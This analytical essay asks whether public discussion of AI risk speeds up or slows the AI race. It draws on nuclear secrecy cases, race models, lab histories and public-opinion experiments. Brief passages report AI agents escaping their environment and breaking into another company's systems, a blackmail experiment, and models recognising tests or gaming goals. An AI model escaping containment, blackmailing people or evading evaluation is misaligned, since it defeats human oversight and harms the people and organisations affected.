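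The magazine sent the article to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. The government asked it not to publish, then sued under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which can make information secret even if someone works it out from public sources. The government argued that the article would help foreign powers build a hydrogen bomb sooner, according to a New Zealand newspaper's report, *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb*. Judge Robert Warren blocked publication in March 1979. According to Macmillan's *The Evolution of Censorship*, he feared that a mistaken ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

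Weapons experts disagreed about the danger. Morland's introduction to *The 1979 Bethe–Kidder Correspondence* says that the judge relied on Hans Bethe, a famous physicist who supported the ban, while Ray Kidder, a government nuclear weapons designer, became the main witness against it.

Meanwhile the lawsuit encouraged other people to look for the secret. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, ran a hydrogen bomb design contest and wrote a long letter about the weapon to a senator. A Wisconsin newspaper printed the letter in September, and the government dropped the case the next day. Morland's article then appeared unchanged. The Progressive said that the attempt to suppress it had disclosed far more technical information than the article contained. The magazine had an interest in saying so, but the suit clearly made the article more credible. A foreign weapons scientist would otherwise have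 had little reason to trust an activist's sketch, and *Twenty Years After* (1999), a bulletin of the Federation of American Scientists, notes that the sketch did contain mistakes.

The magazine won a famous victory and a much larger audience. Foreign governments probably gained little, since building the bomb would still take the resources of at least a medium-sized state. The government had kept the design out of print for about 25 years, although the case is often cited as proof that secrecy fails. The government's mistake was trying to suppress one article in open court, which drew everyone's attention to it.

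### A warning about mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of gloves. Life uses only one form of each. Its proteins, for example, are made of left-handed building blocks. A mirror bacterium would have all these molecules reversed. By 2024, chemists had made some mirror molecules. Nobody had made a mirror cell, though a few biologists hoped to.

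Immune systems recognise many invaders by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack it. If so, it could spread through people, animals and crops with little to stop it. A group of biologists, immunologists and ecologists spent months discussing this possibility privately. In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in the journal *Science*, along with a technical report of about 300 pages. They said nobody should create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence of safety, and that funders should refuse to pay for the work.

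The group deliberated in private but published its argument in detail. Publication gave little immediate help to anyone who wanted to do harm, because nobody knew how to make a mirror cell, and the authors thought that doing so was at least a decade away. The general worry was also already public, since *Wired* had written about it in 2010. The scientists most likely to make a mirror cell were well-meaning researchers, who could avoid the danger only if they knew about it. One of the authors, the biologist Kate Adamala, had worked towards making such a cell herself and gave up the project.

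The scientists studying the risks of mirror bacteria had to stay silent only until specialists in several fields had tried to find a mistake. A few dozen people can keep a temporary secret much more easily than a permanent one, and there is no sign that any rival learned from the delay. At meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, scientists discussed how far research should go. Some worried that broad limits would block useful work on mirror molecules, which might make longer-lasting drugs. Others wanted research to stop well before a living mirror cell, perhaps before anyone built a mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins.

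It is too early to call the warning a success, because nobody was close to building a mirror bacterium. The warning may also have given someone malicious the idea, and that harm might not appear for years. But Adamala's decision shows that a public warning can change what a scientist chooses to build, at least when she has little to lose by stopping.

### How AI differs

In early 1939 two teams could have kept the neutron result quiet, at least for a while. Many more groups are working on advanced AI. Suppose each rival group has a 10% chance per year of finding the researcher's combination, independently of the others. The chance that at least one finds it within a year is 19% with two groups and 88% with 20. With 20 groups, her silence would probably keep the combination from all of them for less than a year. The groups aren't fully independent, because they read the same papers and hire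 each other's staff, but that may also lead them towards the same idea at the same time. This happened even in 1939, when the Paris and Columbia teams found the fission neutrons independently within weeks of each other, as Weart describes.

Commercial pressure also makes the physicists' solution harder to copy. Szilard and Breit could protect an author's credit by recording the date of a paper and printing it later. A company that delays a valuable discovery may lose customers, and recording the date would not make up for that loss. Companies have reasons to hide their techniques from rivals, but they also have reasons to use them quickly and to tell investors how powerful the results will be. Ordinary business secrecy therefore protects technical information better than forecasts, and it does not slow the company that holds the secret.

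The Soviet Union had excellent physicists and stolen plans but very little uranium. A. K. Chernyshev (2025), of Russia's main nuclear weapons laboratory, thinks that because of this shortage, deciding earlier to speed up the project would hardly have produced a bomb much sooner. The scarce resource in AI is computing power, and better techniques can reduce how much of it a developer needs. This is a reason to take technical secrecy more seriously in AI than the nuclear cases alone suggest, even if the secrecy lasts only a short time.

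The danger of AI is also much better known than that of mirror bacteria was in 2024. The people building the most powerful systems have heard the general warning and carried on, often because they expect great benefits or fear that a rival will build them first. Repeating the warning probably won't stop them the way a new argument stopped Adamala, though new evidence might. Silence also reveals less than it did in 1942, because AI companies already withhold so much that a rival would learn little from one more missing paper. The rival would learn more from whom the companies hire and what they buy.

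## Does public discussion intensify the race to build AI?

Keeping a technique private can delay rivals who don't have it. But many AI developers already know roughly how to proceed, and public discussion might make them hurry or persuade newcomers to join the race. Two formal models show when knowledge about rivals makes a race more dangerous, but the history of the leading AI companies is more useful for judging how essays and warnings affect the race.

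### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, *c*, is set by chance, with every value from 0 to μ equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow the work, so a team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's safety level, and otherwise succeeds.

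A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Abandoning every precaution adds at most one point to a team's score, so the larger μ is, the more skill matters relative to skipping precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium in three cases, which differ in what the teams know. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose two teams, A and B, compete with *e* = 1 and μ = 2.

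If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of *s* = μ/(*en*), capped at 1. Here that is 2/(1 × 2) = 1, or complete safety. A team that gave up one percentage point of safety would raise its chance of winning by half a point. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its AI would now be one point more likely to cause a disaster. The gain and the loss cancel out, so neither team has a reason to take the risk.

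If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again capped at 1. In this example that is half its capability. A stronger team is more careful because it expects to win anyway, while a weaker team takes more risk. If A's capability is 1.6 and B's is 1.2, A chooses a safety level of 0.8 and scores 0.8, while B chooses 0.6 and scores 0.6. A wins, with a 20% chance of disaster.

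If both teams know both capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, up to 1. A leads by 0.4, so its safety level falls to 0.4 and the chance of disaster rises from 20% to 60%. B could score 1.2 by dropping every precaution, and A has to match that to stay ahead. But if B's capability were only 0.4, A could take every precaution and still win, so learning B's capability would cut the risk from 20% to zero.

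Averaged over all the capabilities that the teams might have, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Race | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, μ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

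In this model, teams are always safest when they know nothing, which Armstrong and colleagues presented as an example of an information hazard. But teams that know only their own capability can be more dangerous than teams that know everyone's, as in the third row, where cutting corners matters more and the teams are less hostile.

In this example, the number of teams affects the risk more than what the teams know. Going from two teams to five raises the risk by at least 25 percentage points in every column. An extra team can lower the risk, but only when skill matters a great deal and each team knows just its own capability.

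### How much a small lead is worth

The highest score always wins in that model, but research also involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, therefore added a number *m* for decisiveness, meaning how far a small lead settles the race. If two states have scores *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

exp(*mk*₁) ÷ [exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)]

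At *m* = 0, each state has a 50% chance of winning, regardless of who leads. A state that leads by 0.4 wins 60% of the time at *m* = 1, 92% at *m* = 6 and almost always at *m* = 20. As *m* grows without limit, the leader becomes certain to win, as in the earlier model.

Learning a rival's capabilities makes states compete less if they are far apart, but cut corners on safety if they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the balance between these effects depends on *m*. In the example they plotted, with enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities made the race more dangerous than private knowledge when *m* was above 6, and generally safer when it was lower. When *m* is low, luck is likely to decide the race, so a state gains little by abandoning safety, even if it knows that its rival is close. Weak states that don't know their rivals' capabilities are also slower to stop taking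 risks.

They illustrated this with real races. During the missile gap, the United States wrongly believed it was far behind and hurried to build missiles. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed everyone that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in space. The Americans had not been treating their own satellite as urgent, but they launched one about four months later. By contrast, South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret, and no rival raced against it because none knew how far it had got.

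The missile example supports only half of the theory. By 1961 the Americans had learned that the Soviets had only four long-range missiles to their own 40. According to the model, that should have calmed them, but by 1965 they had more than 1,000. The Manhattan Project is similar. Albert Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one. But when the scientists at Los Alamos had reason to think that Germany had failed, nearly all of them stayed. Neither model includes the budgets, careers and habits that a race creates, which can outlast the fear that started it.

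For AI, whether to publish how close the leading companies are depends mainly on how decisive a small lead would be. Someone who thinks AI will soon improve itself rapidly may believe that a lead of a few months would decide the race. If so, the models support hiding how close the companies are. Someone who expects AI to change the world gradually, with many chances to catch up, has more reason to want this information published.

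Neither model covers essays on timelines. Rivals can learn how close they are from a public ranking of companies' AI systems, but if the researcher with the two techniques published her date, A and B would learn nothing about each other. In both models, every team also already knows about the prize and wants it. Public discussion could still change the models' inputs by attracting more teams, making them more hostile, or convincing them that a small lead decides everything.

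### Did the warnings create the competitors?

In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Ben Landau-Taylor (2025) argued that people who warned about superintelligent AI had inspired more teams to build it by spreading the belief that it was possible and enormously powerful. He thought they had done more than anyone else to speed up the work they feared.

He traced the connections company by company. Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, donated to MIRI and met DeepMind's founder at a MIRI event. Elon Musk and the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter at an AI safety conference in early 2015 and co-founded OpenAI within a year. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, citing ideas about alignment, and FTX soon invested $500 million in it.

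People had foreseen this by 2013, when Landau-Taylor asked two leaders of the movement, including the head of MIRI, why they expected a campaign about the danger to help when it might inspire people to speed up AI. Both said this was entirely plausible, and neither argued that the benefits would outweigh the harm.

Some of the connections are weaker than he suggested. He called Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to AI safety, a critical early investor in DeepMind. Tallinn responded to a similar claim in the forum thread *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, saying he had not invested in the first round and had ended up with about 1% of the company. By 2014 DeepMind didn't need believers' money. *Book review*, a forum post about Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, says Google bought the company that year although Facebook had offered more. Thiel's early money may have decided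 whether DeepMind existed, but large companies already wanted to build AI.

The evidence about OpenAI is better because its founders left a written record. In May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Musk that it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The email is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection largely from Musk's lawsuit against Altman. In November, according to emails that OpenAI published, Altman planned to require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity.

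Altman has also credited the warnings directly. In 2023 he wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky had, in his opinion, done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Musk gave a different account in April 2026, when he testified in court that OpenAI exists because Larry Page, Google's co-founder, had called him a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life (Fortune, 2026).

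Both men had reasons to shape their accounts. Musk wanted to win his lawsuit, and in 2015 Altman was writing to a rich potential backer who already feared Google. But the early email and the later testimony both support the claim that they founded OpenAI partly because they didn't trust Google with dangerous AI.

Karnofsky worried that people who heard about AI's power would miss the danger and see AI mainly as a competition. But Altman and Musk believed that powerful AI could be disastrous, and this was part of why they tried to build it before Google did. Explaining the risk more carefully might not have changed their minds.

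This history is also a problem for advocates of privacy, because private meetings can give a dangerous idea to the few people rich enough to act on it. Yudkowsky's essays and Bostrom's book were public, but several crucial conversations were private. Musk quarrelled with Page in private, and the organisers of the 2015 conference kept journalists out and applied the Chatham House Rule. That year Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, invited Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman to a private meeting about the company's safety. According to Mallaby, they used what they heard there about DeepMind's plans against Hassabis.

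It is harder to say what would have happened without the warnings. Altman told an interviewer that it is "impossible to overstate" how far outside the mainstream AGI was in 2014, according to Fortune (2025). In another interview, transcribed by The Singju Post, he said that the decision to start OpenAI was close to a coin flip, partly because DeepMind seemed impossibly far ahead. If the decision was that close, the warnings could have settled it even if their influence was small.

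If the warnings raised the chance that somebody would start OpenAI from 20% to 50%, and OpenAI's existence brought transformative AI forward by three years, then the warnings brought transformative AI forward by about 11 months on average. The three-year figure is the weaker assumption, because Google might have built similar systems somewhat later without OpenAI. It already had money, computers and excellent researchers, and in 2017 its staff published the transformer, the design behind modern language models.

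However, OpenAI clearly changed how companies competed. Developers had been cautious about releasing new models, but Mallaby says OpenAI hurried out ChatGPT in 2022 because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release something similar. ChatGPT's success made it much harder for other companies to go slowly, and Hassabis said five months later that it was "wartime". The warnings had helped to create both OpenAI and Anthropic, which supports Landau-Taylor's argument. But OpenAI hurried because it didn't know its rival's plans, as also happened during the missile gap, and Anthropic could have prevented this by saying publicly that it had no release planned.

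Landau-Taylor is therefore probably right that the warnings helped create OpenAI and Anthropic, which added competitors. But it doesn't follow that silence would have been safer. Google might have kept its lead and been more patient, or companies with less interest in safety might have filled the gap. The people who gave the warnings also started the research that developers now rely on to make AI safe.

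### "Situational Awareness" and the race with China

Landau-Taylor expected the same mistake to happen again with governments. He thought that if campaigners persuaded the US government that AI was too important to leave to private companies, it would fund AI for military purposes, as it had with other powerful technologies.

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had fired that spring, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays totaling about 165 pages. He thought AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible, and that AI systems could then automate AI research and make years of progress in months. He expected the US government to become deeply involved by 2027 or 2028. He argued that the free world had to reach superintelligence before China did, because whoever had it first could gain an overwhelming military advantage.

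He wanted the public to hear his strategy but wanted AI companies to guard their techniques far more closely, because he thought China could easily steal them. This applies Krakovna's rule of sharing strategy and guarding technique to a race. He also argued that a large lead would make the United States safer, because a country two years ahead could spend months on safety without losing its lead, while a country two months ahead could not. Similarly, in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader that knows its rival's capability can take more precautions when its lead is larger.

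But readers in Beijing can follow the same argument. If an American expert says that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the others, Chinese officials have a reason to try harder, and their efforts then seem to confirm his claim. The essays contained little information about how capable China was, but they could persuade both sides that a small lead was decisive and that the other side's victory would be intolerable, which the models call enmity. In the two-team example with μ = 2 and every capability known, increasing enmity from 0.5 to 1 raises the risk of disaster from 23% to 42%.

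Some evidence suggests that American officials moved towards Aschenbrenner's position. In November 2024, five months after his essays appeared, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. The timing doesn't show that the commission got the idea from him. Aschenbrenner also started an investment fund based on his predictions, so he had a financial stake in them, though he may have started the fund because he believed what he wrote.

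Defenders of public discussion can reply that the two governments were already competing. In 2017 China announced a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT appeared and 20 months before *Situational Awareness*. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed Washington by releasing a model that rivalled leading American ones. Like Sputnik, the release was more convincing evidence that a rival was close than an essay could be.

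This reply shows that rivalry over AI would have existed without Aschenbrenner, but not that it would have had the same aim. Governments can compete over chips, exports and ordinary military uses without trying to be first to superintelligence, and essays like his may have encouraged them to make that the goal.

Competition with China also explains little about how the American companies began to race. In his email of May 2015, Altman named Google as the rival, not China. Mallaby's reviewer doubted that competition with China had made the American race almost impossible to stop, and suspected that people use China as an excuse for a competition they want for other reasons. The reviewer added that countries more hostile to each other than the United States and China had still agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

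In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus blamed loud predictions of imminent AGI for persuading the government to believe them and try to seize the technology. He objects partly because he thinks the predictions were wrong.

By the summer of 2026 the US government was taking powerful AI seriously, but it was holding companies back. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had delayed the full release of another after officials judged it similarly capable. Landau-Taylor had predicted a push for faster development, but these restrictions slowed the release of American AI. Still, export controls are meant to keep technology from foreign rivals, so a government that wanted to win a race might use them too.

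### Telling people what AI can already do

Public discussion of AI includes test results as well as forecasts and warnings. In 2023 Paul Christiano considered whether safety researchers should publish what existing AI systems could and couldn't do. His colleagues at ARC Evals, the group that became METR, were testing language model agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task step by step. Some people concerned about safety feared that publishing the results would attract investment and show developers what to improve.

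Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, accepted that sharing such information could intensify the race, but his self-described wild guess was that the benefits were five to ten times as large as the harm from faster progress. He thought realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk from AI by tens of percent. Developers who underestimate their systems may protect them badly or trust tests that the systems can recognize as tests, and governments are unlikely to act on dangers they don't know about.

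He expected the harm to be smaller for several reasons. The people pushing AI forward fastest already used these systems every day, so published tests would mostly inform outsiders. Many of them were already spending as fast as shortages of chips and trained staff allowed, so getting a few more people excited would add little. He also doubted that most ideas depended on any one publication. For example, within two months of GPT-3's release, several people independently discovered that the model did better when it wrote out its reasoning.

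Christiano also thought that slower progress later might offset the harm from some acceleration. If developers made the easy improvements to agents now, they couldn't make them later, when AI was more dangerous. He guessed that speeding up progress by one day in 2023 would slow it by half a day later, though he thought anything from 0 to 0.9 days was reasonable. He also guessed that a later day would be worth about twice as much for technical safety work, because researchers could then study systems closer to the dangerous ones. On those figures, the loss and the gain are equal (0.5 × 2 = 1). He thought later time was worth even more for policy, which would make the gain slightly larger than the loss, but he still strongly discouraged anyone from speeding up agents on purpose.

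Part of his argument has not held up well. He thought agents were an unusually safe kind of AI because people could read the steps agents took, and that agents might become as useful as humans before they seriously gamed their goals. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped the environment they were supposed to stay in and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused parts of its work on more advanced models. But the episode supports his other claim, that people respond to evidence of what AI can do, because a published incident did more to slow one company, at least for a while, than years of general warnings had.

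His estimate weighs the speed of the whole field against how well everyone understands it. It leaves out Emery-Xu and colleagues' concern about companies knowing how close their rivals are, which test results also reveal. Researchers could reduce this problem by describing what current AI systems can do without ranking the companies that make them, though readers can often work out the ranking.

### Warnings that bring rivals together

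Public statements can also help people to stop a race in which nobody trusts anyone else to slow down. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It said that these companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, that there was a real risk of AI advancing faster than people could understand or control it, and that competitive pressure kept any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately controlling the pace of AI progress.

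An open letter from employees of frontier AI labs called for the ability to pace AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) counted 1,224 signatures a day later and thought this distinction had helped attract them. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and its signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. An early tally found 546 signatures from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind, together about 4% of their combined staff.

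The letter gave employees of rival companies the common knowledge that Ngo had wanted from public discussion. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, said he was glad that this was "consensus across labs". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described growing agreement among AI developers that a slowdown might soon be necessary.

Nate Soares thought the letter was too soft. It opened by saying that AI could create a much better future but wasn't guaranteed to, which he compared to engineers praising a bridge that many of them expected to collapse. He also complained that "emerging risks" could mean either today's security failures or the replacement of humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was ambiguous but thought it had to be, because a blunter letter would have had fewer signatures.

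That compromise carries the risk that Karnofsky saw in one-sided warnings. The letter said publicly that the leading companies might soon automate AI research, but was much vaguer about how this could end in disaster. A government could also read a call to control the pace as an attempt by those companies to preserve their lead. The letter reduced these risks by asking for an international effort and saying that competition trapped countries as well as companies.

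In September, a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) went further, calling on AI companies to negotiate a common pace that outsiders could verify, without waiting for governments. Pachocki wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. Such statements also carry legal risks. That month, chatbot subscribers sued four companies, alleging that their leaders' support for a slowdown was an illegal agreement between competitors.

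The companies kept competing in the meantime. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, while its chief scientist was warning about the pace. The letter may have made a slowdown easier to arrange, but there is little evidence that it slowed anyone by itself. Its effect is also hard to separate from the effect of the attack on Hugging Face, which had become public only days before.

If governments arrange a slowdown, they will need to measure each developer's progress to verify that it is keeping to the agreed pace. Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model favours ignorance about rivals, but they warned that secrecy could prevent teams from building the trust they need to reach an agreement. Companies could show their progress to inspectors but not to one another. They could then prove that they were keeping to the agreed pace without telling a rival that it had almost caught up.

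## What citizens and AI models take from published claims

Public arguments about AI reach rival companies and governments as well as citizens, who hear them mostly through headlines. Developers also train AI models on much of the same text. Some people fear that citizens will panic, worry about the wrong dangers, or stop listening once a forecast turns out wrong. A newer fear is that descriptions of AI behaving badly will teach AI models to behave badly. Researchers have tested several of these fears in experiments, but not all of them.

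### Do warnings about extinction distract people?

Critics often say that talk of human extinction distracts people from the harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments in the first half of 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. One group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read only about present harms or only about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style the same across groups.

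The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. That is about 7% of the scale's range, too small a shift to call panic. The clearest sign that such headlines distract people from present harms came in the second experiment, where they lowered ratings of the impact of those harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. But this result just missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of comparisons they made, and it did not reappear among the 4,800 people in the third experiment. In that experiment, people in every group thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe.

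This is good evidence against the idea that worrying about extinction leaves people less able to worry about present harms, but it tells us less about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to see AI as human, notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A parliament with time for only one AI bill can neglect present harms even if every voter cares about both those harms and extinction.

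### Telling people when AI will arrive

Another experiment comes close to testing what would happen if the researcher with the two techniques published only her date. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave American adults a short text in which experts predicted that AI could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses. One group read that this would happen in 2026, another in 2030 and a third in 2060. The 2,440 participants also included a control group that received no date.

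Only the group given a 2060 date for transformative AI worried significantly more about losing jobs than the control group did, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). The 2026 group did not, so a nearer date did not seem to frighten people more. Taken together, the three groups given dates were somewhat more concerned about unemployment than the control group, but their views on policy hardly changed. According to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), support did not rise for policies including universal basic income, limits on automation and money for retraining. The university's press office seems to have misreported the result slightly when it first wrote that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which is hard to reconcile with the abstract or with its own later account.

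Menon and Zhang suggested that the 2060 forecast may have worked best because people found it more believable. That would fit *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), a Swedish survey in which the public thought transformative AI unlikely and people who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly tended to expect uncontrollable superintelligence later. In early 2024, a forecast for 2026 may have sounded absurd. People have seen a great deal of progress since, so the same experiment might turn out differently now.

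The result should reassure the researcher if she fears causing a panic, but discourage her if she hopes her date will make voters demand action. It is only weak evidence about Karnofsky's fear that people who hear only a date will want to race. The policies in the survey did include more funding for AI research, and dates did not noticeably change support for them. But the survey did not ask participants whether their country should build powerful AI first, and Karnofsky worried most about security officials, who may react differently from the average adult.

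A vivid story may influence people more than a date does. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes a system that helps people write a story about their own lives in a future where some policy risk has come true. The experiment covered cuts to science and attacks on satellites, not AI. In both cases, people who co-wrote a story felt closer to the risk than people who read an ordinary short description, by a little under 0.4 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary.) Their views on satellite security shifted by 0.54 standard deviations, but their views on science funding shifted by only 0.16. So making a danger feel close can change what people want governments to do, but how much depends heavily on the danger.

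A long discussion may also change people's views more than a headline does. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people at a talk at Harvard that included a two-sided conversation. Their median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe, if developers build advanced AI unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. People who knew least about the subject beforehand tended to change their estimates most. But the audience had chosen to attend and already thought the danger very high, and the survey had no control group. The result supports the view that people can follow the argument when somebody explains it at length, but it doesn't show how a typical audience would respond.

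### How a most likely year became a prophecy

People also worry that the public will stop listening when a predicted date passes or a forecaster changes it. No experiment seems to have measured this. The best case to study is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), because they revised their forecast in public and newspapers around the world covered it.

"AI 2027" is a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. It has two endings, and in one of them AI kills almost everyone in 2030. Its writers chose 2027 because they thought it was about the most likely single year, which is different from thinking it likely. Suppose a forecaster gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 17% in 2028 and 14% in 2029, with the remaining 49% spread thinly over later years. The most likely year (the mode) is 2027, but the forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance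 that AI will arrive later. The median, the date by which AI is as likely as not to have arrived, is the end of 2029.

When *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2028, and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median had moved to the end of 2030. Inc reported this under a headline that began "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027". In Croatia, Bug likewise reported in its headline, *Predviđao je da će AI uništiti čovječanstvo do 2027*, that he had predicted the destruction of humanity by 2027 but had now changed his mind. Both headlines reduced a range of probabilities to a single year, and they placed the extinction, which happens in only one of the scenario's two endings, three years earlier than the scenario does.

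The AI Futures Project replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, complaining that the Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror had implied it was confident about 2027. Several newspapers had also compared its old most likely year with a newer median, which made the revision look larger than it was. In the invented forecast above, if the median moved one year, from the end of 2029 to the end of 2030, a reporter who made this mistake would announce a three-year delay. Some newspapers also attributed Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo, who is better known.

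The group was partly responsible for the confusion. It had put the year in the title and had not displayed its medians prominently. Its forecasting website also showed results from Lifland's settings by default, though it labelled them. The group did not add a note to the scenario explaining that 2027 was only the most likely year until seven months after publication. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), Lifland said the title had made people fix on the date more than the team expected. He still thought many readers had moved in the right direction, towards taking seriously that AI could arrive soon.

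Some journalists reported the forecast more accurately. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, from Romania, kept the qualification that 2027 was a "most likely" estimate and that other members of the team expected later dates. The Independent quoted Kokotajlo's "around 2030" and mentioned his uncertainty. At least one academic misread the scenario too. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025), a critique by a management scholar, treats it as asserting that superintelligent AI will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. But the team had also written an ending in which people survive, and Lifland told AXRP that he put the chance of a misaligned AI killing everyone at less than 50%.

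The group shows little sign of having lost its influential audience since it revised its forecast. In July 2026 it gave Axios an early look at its next report, which called for delaying superintelligence until 2040. That September Kokotajlo testified before a US Senate subcommittee, according to AI Futures Project. But reporters and senators who follow AI closely are the most likely to understand a revised forecast, so their continued interest doesn't show that ordinary readers still trust him. The hardest test of the group's credibility also won't come until 2027.

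The dates have since moved again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought forward Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace a leading company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that progress was at 70–90% of the pace of the original scenario. A reader who decided in January that there was no longer cause for alarm would have drawn the wrong lesson from an honest correction.

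Some commentators also fear that alarming headlines will make companies disclose less. Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, raised this concern after Anthropic's report of its blackmail experiment made headlines. She noted that OpenAI had released a model without a safety report and that Google had published one late. Both happened in the two months before the blackmail headlines, so those headlines cannot have caused them. Her fear is reasonable, but it is still a guess about companies' incentives.

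### Has AI become a partisan subject?

If loud warnings made AI the cause of one political party, the other might oppose safety measures on principle, as has happened with climate policy in the United States. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested how people respond when politicians discuss AI. In late 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about automation and AI from an invented politician. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions.

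In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The statements mostly weakened the opinions people already held, since optimists responded more to pessimism and pessimists to optimism. Battiston and colleagues found no significant difference between left-wing and right-wing participants. Among people willing to sign a petition, the optimistic and balanced statements increased the share who chose a balanced petition over one that was strongly for or against the technology.

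Two other results should make campaigners cautious. About 43% of participants said they would sign a petition, but only around 3% signed one online. When Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the statements no longer had any detectable effect on their policy views. One speech evidently neither divides a country nor builds a movement, though years of speeches from party leaders might have a different effect.

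A less reassuring survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians, *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, found that people's beliefs about who will gain and lose from AI already differ by party preference, which politicians could easily exploit. These beliefs concern consumers and jobs, so they may come more from older disagreements about the economy than from anything safety researchers have published.

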